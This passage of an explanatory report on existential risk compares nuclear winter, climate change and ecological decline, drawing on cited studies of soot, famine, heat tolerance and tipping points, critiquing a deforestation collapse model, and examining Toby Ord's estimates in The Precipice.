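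Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a column of dry air would have to start at least 60°C hotter than its surroundings to rise that far. Dry firestorms in their simulations were at most half that much hotter, but moist plumes, which condensation heated further, reached the stratosphere. This supports Robock's objection about condensation, since a model that omits it will keep the soot too low. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is still uncertain, because the same moisture can fall as rain and take soot with it, and the Academies' committee calls that removal a major unknown.

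Together, these studies make it likely that a heavily fuelled firestorm in moist air would send soot into the stratosphere. It is much less certain how many modern cities would burn that way. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. A comment on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* argues that this makes it wrong to average the two camps' results, because a city either produces a firestorm or doesn't. The average would describe a war that neither camp expects. A risk estimate can avoid this problem by giving each outcome its own probability.

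The dispute also has a political side. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists and civilian laboratories tend to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt them. He thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in the result, because a nuclear winter would harm even a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation. He grants that neither side is politically neutral. His division is a little too neat, though, because simulations at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, produced cooling when there was enough fuel.

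The National Academies committee did not take sides. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate cooling or deaths for any of its four war scenarios. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the response of human societies. It recommended that different teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

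### Cooling and famine

Coupe and colleagues simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. After a year, the Earth's average surface temperature was 9.5°C below normal. Much of the Northern Hemisphere froze in summer. Sunlight at the surface fell to 30–40% of normal for the first six months and stayed below 40% for three years. Recovery took about ten years, though slowly warming oceans kept temperatures slightly low for up to 15.

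An older model gave similar cooling, although its soot lasted longer. This agreement supports the climate physics in the models, but it is not evidence that a war would produce 150 million tonnes of soot, because both models assumed that amount.

A nuclear winter on this scale would still be far milder than the impact winter after Chicxulub, when there were tens of billions of tonnes of soot and light fell well below 1% of normal.

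*Extinction of the human species* cites the best-known famine estimates, in which more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The researchers who made these estimates fed simulated weather into crop and fishery models and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. They used a world population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries in the study.

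| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and power of each (tonnes of TNT) | Killed directly | Without food by end of year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15,000 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15,000 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50,000 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100,000 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100,000 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100,000 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

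In every row, far more people starve than die in the attacks, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war. The smallest war would kill about 4% of humanity, too few to count as a global catastrophe by either the 10% or the 25% threshold. Famine deaths pass 10% of humanity at 16 million tonnes of soot and 25% at 37 million.

These numbers depend heavily on how people behave. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food would stop and all stored food would run out in the first year. They also assumed that each country would give half of its livestock grain to people and divide its food to keep as many people as possible alive, leaving the rest with nothing. If the whole world instead shared its food evenly, gave all of its livestock grain to people and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, and 2.5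 billion fewer people would die than under the first set of assumptions in the same weather.

No amount of sharing would be enough in the largest war, where crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years.

The researchers also left out other factors that could push the estimates either way. Farmers would save lives by switching to hardier crops, while shortages of fuel and fertiliser would cause more deaths. Hot soot would also destroy ozone, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the additional deaths from skin cancer this light would cause in the United States, China and Russia. It reuses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, so its estimates also depend on the unsettled question of how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

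### Whether anyone would survive

The United Nations is reviewing the effects of nuclear war for the first time since 1988. The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts to a Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War after a vote in which 144 countries were in favour and Britain, France and Russia were against, according to UNA-UK. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that the panel consulted governments and scientists in New York in April 2026. The panel's own report is due in 2027. Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times.

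Existing models do not support the claim that nuclear war would cause human extinction. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, the famine estimate is that about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. Subtracting everyone killed directly would still leave 1 billion. However, the estimate does not cover the following two years, when harvests would be worst, so the number could fall further.

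Survivors would be concentrated in a few places. Australia does best in the crop model because wheat would provide about half of its calories and would grow there almost as well in the cooler weather, or better. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on frost-tolerant crops if all its trade stopped. Neither country would be safe, because refugees would probably arrive in large numbers and farms would lose the imported fuel and machine parts they depend on.

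Stored food matters more to human survival than to the number of deaths. Stocks that could feed everyone for four months could feed a tenth of humanity for more than three years, if those people were near the stocks and could keep control of them. Distributing food so unequally would be cruel and would kill more people, but it might still keep some alive through the nuclear winter.

People could also produce foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and edible bacteria raised on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, but warns that much depends on how far industry, energy and trade keep working. A village could harvest seaweed and grow mushrooms, but it could not build factories that turn gas into protein, and hardly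 anyone could build them in the first year of a famine.

Extinction would require all of this to fail everywhere. If a war and its famine killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people, 80 million would survive. Even a 99.9% death toll would leave 8 million, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began. *Extinction of the human species* therefore judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

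Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. The sky would clear within about a decade, and survivors in the Southern Hemisphere would keep their buildings, metals, seeds, books and many of the people who know how to use them. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the population, but the plague did not damage fields or block sunlight, and medieval farmers did not depend on factories on other continents. Survivors of a nuclear winter would also have to rebuild with most of the easily reached coal and oil gone, the difficulty Bostrom raised. The Academies' committee adds that soot and spreading ice could set off a long-lasting ice age. Coupe and colleagues saw no sign of one in their 20-year simulation, in which the climate recovers.

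### Working through the chain

The table below uses illustrative numbers to show which of these uncertainties matters most. The first figure follows the experts' yearly rate. The second is based on their view that about a third of the risk comes from war between Russia and NATO or between China and the United States, and it also allows for some of those wars stopping early. The remaining figures are guesses.

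| Step, given the ones before it | Chance | Plausible range | Final risk across that range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear war kills over 10 million people this century | 20% | 5% to 60% | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| It becomes an all-out war between major powers | 25% | 10% to 50% | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 3,500 |
| Over 100 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere | 40% | 10% to 90% | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 3,100 |
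| The cooling ruins most of the world's harvests | 90% | 80% to 100% | 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 6,300 |
| Famine kills more than half of humanity | 80% | 50% to 95% | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 5,800 |
| The survivors die out or never rebuild | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | 1 in 690,000 to 1 in 690 |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 1.4% chance (about 1 in 70) of a famine that kills more than half of humanity this century. Multiplying by the last probability as well gives an existential risk of about 1 in 7,000. The final column shows how this existential risk changes when one probability varies and the others stay fixed.

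The last step, whether people could live through the famine and rebuild, changes the estimated existential risk by a factor of 1,000, compared with 12 for the chance of war and 9 for the soot. The long dispute over firestorms therefore matters a great deal for the expected number of deaths but much less for the existential risk. The chain leaves out some routes to disaster, such as radioactive fallout and a smaller war that breaks up a fragile world economy, so the true risk could be higher than the estimate.

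Nuclear war ranks above asteroid impact as a risk of mass death for almost any choice of inputs. Even if the first five probabilities are all at the bottom of their ranges, the risk of a famine that kills more than half of humanity is 1 in 5,000 this century. The chance of an asteroid larger than 1 km hitting the Earth in that time is only 1 in 120,000, and the impact might well kill fewer people.

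The ranking by existential risk is less secure, but the margin is large. A 10 km object has about a 1 in 3 million chance of hitting Earth this century. Even if such an impact were certain to end humanity, nuclear war would carry the greater risk, given the first five chances in the table, unless its survivors had less than about a 1 in 43,000 chance of dying out or never rebuilding.

Because the chances multiply, a risk factor such as warming that made war 10% more likely would also raise the final risk by 10%, adding about 1 in 70,000 in this case.

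## Climate change and the decline of ecosystems

Warming could make nuclear war more likely, but it could also do great harm without a war. Heat might leave too little habitable land for humanity to survive. Long before that, lost harvests, migration and conflict might cause the collapse of societies that could have coped with the heat alone. The decline of ecosystems could make both extinction and collapse more likely.

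### How much warming to expect

The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries keep their pledges. Existential risk depends more on the unlikely, much hotter outcomes. Estimates from 2022 put the chance of 4°C of warming under current policies at about 5%, and the chance of 6°C at well under 1%.

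Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, made the best-known case for studying those hotter outcomes. They note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, expects 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Thawing permafrost could add carbon dioxide and methane to human emissions, and droughts and fires could release carbon from the Amazon. Warming will continue after 2100 if emissions continue, so temperatures could eventually exceed those projected for this century.

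### The wet-bulb limit

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it, in hot weather mostly through sweat, which cools the skin as it evaporates. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, shows how far evaporation can cool something. It is well below the air temperature in dry air but equal to it in saturated air, where sweat no longer helps.

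Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, put the limit of human tolerance at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin normally stays at 35°C or below so that heat can flow outwards. If the wet-bulb temperature stays above 35°C for many hours, the body cannot lose heat, however fit the person or strong the wind, and the core warms to a lethal 42 or 43°C.

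In weather data for 1999–2008, Sherwood and Huber found that the most common yearly peak in wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, was 26 to 27°C, and that no place went above 31°C. In their climate model, these peaks rose by 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the poles. The most humid hot places would reach the limit of human heat tolerance if their peaks rose by about 5°C, which takes roughly 7°C of global warming. A typical place would need a rise of 8.5°C, which takes 11 to 12°C of global warming. At 7°C of global warming, small zones would become uninhabitable without artificial cooling. At 10°C, the world would lose nearly half of its habitable land, and at 11 to 12°C, the uninhabitable zones would cover the places where most people now live.

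These figures start from a world that had already warmed by about 0.8°C. Adding that warming makes them comparable with projections that start from pre-industrial times, and brings even the lowest close to 8°C, far above anything likely this century. Sherwood and Huber thought that burning all available fossil fuels could double carbon dioxide 2.75 times by 2300, and that warming could eventually reach 12°C if each doubling caused 4.5°C.

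Later experiments found that people start to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35°C. At Penn State University, young, healthy volunteers did very light activity in a heated chamber. In warm, humid air, their core temperatures began to rise without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C, and in hotter, drier air this happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) combined these results with climate projections and the population expected in 2050. The table gives its estimates of yearly exposure, in billions of person-hours (one person exposed for one hour).

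| Warming above pre-industrial | Above the 35°C limit | Above the measured limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5°C | 0.009 | 44 |
| 2°C | 0.02 | 86 |
| 3°C | 0.8 | 350 |
| 4°C | 5.6 | 1,080 |

At 4°C of warming, using the lower limit raises estimated exposure almost 200-fold. About 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above that limit each year, and 364 million would spend at least three months of such days above it. The port of Al Hudaydah in Yemen would have about 2,400 hours a year above the limit.

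Crossing the measured limit is much less dangerous than crossing the theoretical one. Vecellio and colleagues note that the volunteers' core temperatures were still well below heat stroke levels, and that it would take around six hours of exposure to raise the risk of illness or death. The volunteers were also not used to heat, according to *Why not 35 C*, an article by members of the same group. Weather stations in the Middle East and South Asia have recorded wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C for an hour or two at a time.

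Other estimates of the limit range widely. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) put the survival limit at 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones, with the lowest values in hot, dry air. Environmental Health News' *New research finds humans may overheat faster than we thought* describes a test in which core temperatures began to rise at 26 to 31°C. *HomoTherm* (2026) compared four models of heat exchange, three of which put the limit above 37°C. One reason is that HomoTherm allows core and skin temperatures to rise somewhat, which helps the body shed heat. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, doubts that any single number is adequate, since sun, wind, water and physical effort determine whether a body can cool itself in a particular place.

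The range matters much more for how many people would die in heatwaves than for extinction, which would require heat to kill people everywhere. In a simulation about 12°C warmer than today, Sherwood and Huber found that even Siberia had higher peaks of heat than any in today's tropics. By the Penn State measurements those peaks would be dangerous, but they would come in summer, and people could shelter in cooled rooms, in caves or on high ground. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity, because billions could not afford it, it would not save livestock or outdoor workers, and a power cut could be deadly. These are good reasons to expect an enormous death toll at 12°C, but weaker reasons to expect that no group anywhere would survive.

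### Whether emissions could set off a runaway greenhouse

If Earth lost its oceans, people would have nowhere left to survive. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so warming causes some further warming. Normally this process stops because a warmer Earth also radiates more heat to space. In a runaway greenhouse, there is so much vapour that the outgoing heat reaches a limit, and the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. In a moist greenhouse, which is less extreme, the oceans remain at first, but vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the planet slowly loses its water to space. This will eventually happen to Earth as the Sun grows brighter.

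Fossil fuels do not seem to contain enough carbon to cause a runaway greenhouse effect. Models suggest this would require at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with about 430 ppm today. Estimates of the coal, oil and gas that people could recover range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Each 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon in the air adds 1 ppm, so 3 trillion tonnes would add about 1,400 ppm if all of it stayed there, bringing the total to about 1,840 ppm. But the oceans and plants would absorb a good part of it, and if between half and two-thirds stayed in the air, the total would be 1,130 to 1,370 ppm.

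The margin is smaller for a moist greenhouse. Kemp and colleagues cite a simulation by Popp and colleagues in which carbon dioxide alone, at well under 3,000 ppm, pushed a planet covered entirely by ocean into a moist greenhouse. This result is hard to apply to the real Earth, which was perhaps 10°C warmer than now around 50 million years ago and kept its oceans. The Sun was about half a percent fainter then, but that offsets only about a third of the effect of one doubling of carbon dioxide.

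A sudden jump in temperature is harder to rule out. Low clouds shade large parts of the subtropical oceans, and a simulation cited by Kemp and colleagues suggests these clouds could break up abruptly, adding about 8°C of warming. This happened in the simulation at around 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, when the world would already be about 5°C warmer. The total warming of 13°C would push most places where people now live past the 35°C limit.

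Kemp and colleagues wrote that carbon dioxide could approach this threshold of 1,200 ppm by the end of the century. That would happen only under the highest emissions pathway the IPCC uses, which cheap renewable energy has since made unlikely. People would have to burn another 2.5 to 3.3 trillion tonnes of carbon to reach the threshold, assuming half to two-thirds of it stays in the air. At the present rate of about 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 250 years or more and use up nearly all recoverable fossil fuel. Carbon from thawing permafrost would lower the amount needed, though nobody knows by how much.

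### Tipping points

The breakup of clouds is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible decline at about 2°C of warming. At 6 to 9°C, much of the far larger East Antarctic sheet follows, eventually raising the seas by more than 40 m. They worry most about cascades, in which passing one threshold makes another easier to pass.

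The *Global Tipping Points Report* of October 2025, from a team led by Tim Lenton at the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs had already passed their tipping point, at about 1.2°C of warming. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, is another concern. Older estimates of its chance of collapse at 4°C were 1 to 5%. In August 2025, Drijfhout and colleagues examined climate simulations that run well past 2100 and found that the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions and about a quarter of those with low emissions. These percentages are not quite probabilities, because they are shares of model runs and the models have many assumptions in common, but they do suggest that the older estimates were too low.

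If the Atlantic circulation stopped, northern Europe would cool, and the monsoons of India and West Africa would probably weaken. Hundreds of millions of people depend on that rain to grow their food. The loss of the West Antarctic ice could raise the seas by about 5 m in a century and flood many of Asia's largest cities. Either event would be among the worst disasters in history but would leave the planet habitable, so the existential risk depends on how hungry and displaced people, and their governments, would respond.

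### The chain of failures

*Climate Endgame* is mostly about this chain. Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could plausibly contribute to human extinction, or to the death of a quarter of humanity, which is their threshold for a global catastrophe. They do not argue that heat would kill everyone, and they give no probability of extinction. They also argue that researchers have hardly studied these risks. In one review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed extreme health effects or wider crises such as famine and war.

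Food is the easiest link to measure. According to figures that Kemp and colleagues cite, the chance that the top four maize-growing regions lose more than 10% of their production is 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. A severe nuclear winter could cut the calories from crops by much more, about 90%, but it would end after a decade or so, whereas the maize losses at 4°C would come in most years. Much of the world's maize is fed to animals, so countries could avoid a famine by sharing their grain. If exporters kept it at home, prices would soar in countries that depend on imports.

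Heat would also push people to move. With fairly high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070. Only about 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues found a striking overlap between these places and countries that score high on an index of political instability. They acknowledge that the index reflects today's governments and is only a rough guide to 2070.

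Kemp and colleagues draw an analogy with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when failures in one part of the financial system spread around the world because banks depended on one another. They think food, trade and governments could also fail together, with each failure making the others worse. They add that climate changes played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, though they warn against drawing quick lessons from these. A modern country can import far more food after a failed harvest than a Bronze Age city could, but the same trade links can also spread a crisis from one country to another.

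Finally, warming could make it harder to recover from some other disaster. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, meaning one that does little harm until conditions change. For example, the survivors of a nuclear war would find it much harder to maintain a sea wall than a rich and peaceful country would. One proposed remedy for warming, using aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, carries the same kind of risk because the flights would have to continue. If a war or an economic collapse stopped them, the warming they had prevented would return quickly, when people were least able to cope.

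### The case that extinction is very unlikely

Sceptics reply that the hottest scenarios have become much less likely. About a decade ago, existing policies seemed likely to cause 4°C of warming, with more than a 10% chance of 6°C. Since then, clean energy has become cheap, and scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be about 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. That would be terrible, but it seems unlikely that anyone would develop the technology to mine the deepest coal while cheaper energy was available.

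At more likely temperatures, sceptics expect the damage to slow progress without reversing it. In most projections, farmers produce more food per person in 2050 than today despite warming, because yields keep improving. Economic models that add up damage to farming, health, coasts and other sectors put the cost of 4°C of warming at around 5% of world output. Models that extrapolate from the past effects of temperature on growth give about 25%. Average incomes could rise several-fold by 2100, so on either estimate most people would be richer than now, although people in some poor tropical countries might not be.

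The economic part of this case is weaker than the part about emissions. The models leave out war and most tipping points, which are the risks that worry Kemp and colleagues. Models of this kind have also given strange results at high temperatures. Sherwood and Huber noted that some put the cost of 10°C of warming at 10 to 30% of world output, even though that much warming would make nearly half of the habitable land too hot to live on. A famine may also have little effect on these estimates, because the poorest people produce only a small share of world output.

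Sceptics point out that researchers have found climate to be a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak government. They doubt that warming could be a main cause of a war between the United States and Russia or China. A war between India and Pakistan is more plausible, since both countries face extreme heat and share rivers. In the famine estimates, the largest such war would leave 2.5 billion people without food. That would be a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds, but most of humanity would survive.

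Sceptics who have tried to model the direct risk of extinction struggle to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Their best guess for the indirect risk is about the same, but they say it could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Hardly any researcher thinks climate change is likely to kill everyone directly, as a commenter on the EA Forum post *Climate change problem profile* pointed out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the direct risk is high by comparison. They disagree mostly about the indirect risk, which nobody has measured, and about what to do without a measurement.

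Kemp and colleagues treat ignorance as a reason for caution and suggest comparing policies by their worst outcomes, which requires no probabilities. This rule can justify research and emissions cuts, but it cannot rank climate change against nuclear war, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. Ranking them requires some estimate of how likely the chain of failures is.

In the illustrative figures for nuclear war, a 10% rise in the chance of war added about 1 in 70,000 to an existential risk of 1 in 7,000. If warming instead left the chance of war unchanged but doubled the chance that the survivors would die out or never rebuild, from 1% to 2%, it would add 1 in 7,000, ten times as much. Kemp and colleagues' argument about recovery, the least studied of their arguments, could therefore matter more than the much better-known one about conflict.

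Whether warming could double that chance depends on how hot it gets. At 3°C, survivors would have lost some coasts and tropical farmland, but most of the world's farms would be on land where people had grown crops until the war. The warming would also slightly offset the cold of the nuclear winter. A doubling seems too high at 3°C but is easy to believe at 13°C, which is one reason the small chance of extreme warming deserves attention.

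*Climate change problem profile* guesses that climate change contributes about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks, and ranks this more than ten times below nuclear war or pandemics. The ranking against nuclear war holds only if nuclear war carries a risk of more than 1 in 100. If that risk were 1 in 7,000, nearly all of climate change's contribution would have to come through other dangers. People who agree about the risk from climate change can therefore still rank it differently because they disagree about the risk from nuclear war.

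### Ecosystems and planetary boundaries

People also damage ecosystems in ways that have little to do with the climate, such as clearing land, overfishing and spreading fertiliser and other chemicals. The best-known attempt to measure this damage as a whole is a set of nine planetary boundaries, which the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. Each boundary sets a limit for something scientists can measure, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, the share of the original forest still standing or the rate at which species go extinct. Within these limits, conditions should stay close to those of the past 12,000 years or so, when people developed farming and cities. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and lasting change.

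In September 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research counted seven of the nine planetary boundaries as crossed. Ocean acidification was the latest, after climate change, the loss of species and living ecosystems, land clearance, changes to fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and synthetic chemicals. Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air were still within their boundaries.

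Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, but the boundaries don't specify when serious change would occur. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 ppm, which the atmosphere passed in about 1988. The world's population has since grown from roughly 5 billion to more than 8 billion. Scientists set each boundary at the cautious end of the range in which they think serious change might begin, so crossing one raises the risk of catastrophe but does not necessarily cause it. The decades since 1988 do not prove that 350 ppm was safe to cross, because ice sheets and forests can take centuries to respond.

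Ranking a crossed planetary boundary against nuclear war requires an estimate of the chance that crossing it leads to existential catastrophe within a stated time. Counting the crossed boundaries does not provide this estimate. The boundaries also interact. Clearing a forest, for example, releases carbon, dries the land downwind and destroys habitats, which pushes the world further past several boundaries.

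Ecological decline could most plausibly cause human extinction through food shortages. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them, so without pollinators the world would lose many fruits, nuts and vegetables but keep most of its calories. Eroded soil and failing water supplies would reduce grain harvests too, but region by region and over decades. Farmers would have time to respond, and hunger would increase where they could not. It is hard to see how these losses could kill everyone without another disaster.

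Mass extinctions in the distant past give more cause for worry. According to Kemp and colleagues, climate change played a part in all five of the largest, and by 2100 human carbon emissions may pass thresholds that set off earlier ones. Over longer periods the oceans could lose much of their oxygen, as they did during past extinctions. Sceptics answer that the hot periods of the past 145 million years did not bring such disasters. Mammals survived a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, though some became smaller, which Sherwood and Huber suggest may have helped them lose heat. This is only partly reassuring, because people are releasing carbon faster than any natural event in the geological record did.

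### A model with a 22-year deadline

One widely shared paper does give environmental damage a date. Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, concluded that civilisation has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse and only a few decades before the collapse becomes irreversible. They adapted a model of Easter Island, whose inhabitants cut down their trees. It has two equations, where N is the number of people and R is the area of forest:

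dN/dt = rN(1 − N/βR)

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R₀) − aNR

In the first equation, the population grows by up to 1% a year (r) until it reaches βR, the largest number of people the forest can support. In the second, the forest grows back by up to 0.1% a year (r′) towards its original area of 60 million square kilometres (R₀), while people clear it at a rate that depends on their number and their technology (a). As the forest shrinks, so does the number of people it can support. Eventually the population reaches that number and starts to fall. Bologna and Aquino call this peak the "no-return point".

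The date of the no-return point depends almost entirely on β, the number of people that each square kilometre of forest supports. Bologna and Aquino divided an estimate of the most people the Earth can support, 10 billion, by the original area of forest, which gives about 170. With this value, the model reaches the no-return point 22 years after its start in 2000. They also estimated β from records of population growth, which gives 700 to 900. At 700, the model takes 130 years to reach that point. They consider 170 the most realistic value.

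That value was already impossible when the paper was published. The model starts with 40 million square kilometres of forest, which at 170 people per square kilometre can support 6.8 billion people, but the paper gives the world's population as 7.5 billion. With these numbers, the equations give a peak of about 6.1 billion people around 2020, whereas the real population passed 8 billion in 2022.

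The model wrongly treats forest as the only thing that keeps people alive. It assumes that clearing a square kilometre of forest permanently removes the means to support 170 people, even if farmers then grow enough wheat there to feed them. Forests do support farming by storing carbon, holding soil and helping to bring rain, but nobody has shown that the number of people the Earth can feed falls in strict proportion to forest area. Easter Island also had no other country to trade with.

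The 10% chance of survival comes from a separate assumption. Bologna and Aquino count a civilisation as saved only if, before the no-return point, it can use as much energy as the whole Sun gives off, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 10¹³. They let energy use grow at random, with periods of growth and stagnation, and calculate the average time needed as

(2/α) × ln(4 × 10²⁶ / 10¹³)

where α is the growth rate in good periods. For α they chose 0.345 a year, the pace of Moore's law, by which the number of components on a computer chip doubles every two years. The answer is about 180 years, later than either deadline, so most simulated civilisations collapse. With β at 700, fewer than 10% succeed, and with β at 170 none do. The world's energy use has actually grown by around 2% a year, and at that pace the same increase would take almost 1,600 years. Protecting forests or replanting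 them does not count as a way out, although either would be far easier than capturing all the energy of a star.

Bologna and Aquino also assume a constant rate of clearing per person, which they base on the loss of 2.3 million square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2012, or about 19 million hectares a year. They argue that the rate is unlikely to change much within a few decades, but it has since fallen. People cleared 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, according to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows*, and new growth elsewhere reduced the net loss to 4.12 million. That implies nearly 7 million hectares of new forest a year, about five times the amount in the model's regrowth term.

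At the current net rate of loss, the world's 4.14 billion hectares of forest would last about 1,000 years, compared with the 100 to 200 years that Bologna and Aquino estimated. Tropical forests would disappear much sooner because most clearing happens there. More than 100 countries promised in 2021 to end deforestation by 2030, but clearing in 2024 was 63% above the level needed to stay on track, according to Carbon Brief's *UN report five charts showing how global deforestation is declining*.

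## Toby Ord's estimates in The Precipice

The most cited ranking of existential risks is a table in Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*. It gives his best guess at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. These are the rows that bear on nuclear war, impacts and the environment:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
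| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

Most of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential risk over the next century comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to 3 in 1,000, less than 2% of the total.

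"Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. Adding this row to the one for climate change gives a figure of 1 in 500 for environmental degradation as a whole, twice the figure for nuclear war. Either row alone equals the figure for nuclear war.

### What the numbers are for

Ord explained most of these figures in *#72*, a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said he had kept his own guesses separate from the book's scientific estimates and did not think the evidence required readers to accept the same numbers. He published his guesses because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher.

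Ord wants readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude, and the table's caption adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The researcher Michael Aird thought that was surprisingly precise for such a subject, and argued in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that even the number of zeros is uncertain for most of these risks. One reader replied that the 3 comes from rounding. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten, 1 in 1,000 could mean anything between about 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 320. Two risks with the same entry, such as nuclear war and climate change, could then differ almost tenfold even if Ord is right about both.

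The estimates also take into account what people will do about the risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about 1 in 3 if the world went on mostly ignoring the risks. He expects much of the improvement to come from action on the two largest risks, so doubling his estimates for nuclear war and climate change would not give his estimates for a world that ignores them.

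### How Ord reached the figures for impact and nuclear war

Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 10 km across at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Because the known ones have been tracked, his estimate for the coming century is at least a hundred times lower. Most of his 1 in 1,000,000 must therefore come from comets and smaller asteroids. He thinks comets more than 10 km across hit about as often as asteroids of that size, which gives comets a larger share than Morrison and colleagues did. He was surprised to learn that none of the proposed ways to deflect an asteroid would work on one large enough to threaten extinction, because it would be too heavy.

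His figure for nuclear war is the product of two guesses:

5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war × 2% chance that it ends humanity's potential = 1 in 1,000

The illustrative chain for nuclear war, which ended at 1 in 7,000, also had a 5% chance of an all-out war (20% × 25%). The sevenfold gap between the two results comes entirely from the chance that such a war leads to existential catastrophe, which is 2% in Ord's estimate and about 0.3% in the chain.

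Ord had expected his estimate to be higher. The most persuasive point for him was that the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not suggest it would cause extinction and, when asked, say they cannot see how it could. He thinks New Zealand and south-east Australia could keep some industry going, even without new microprocessors from abroad.

Ord keeps his figure at 2% because of two worries. A future arms race might produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, enough for fallout to threaten the species. A war might also have effects that nobody has thought of. Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years.

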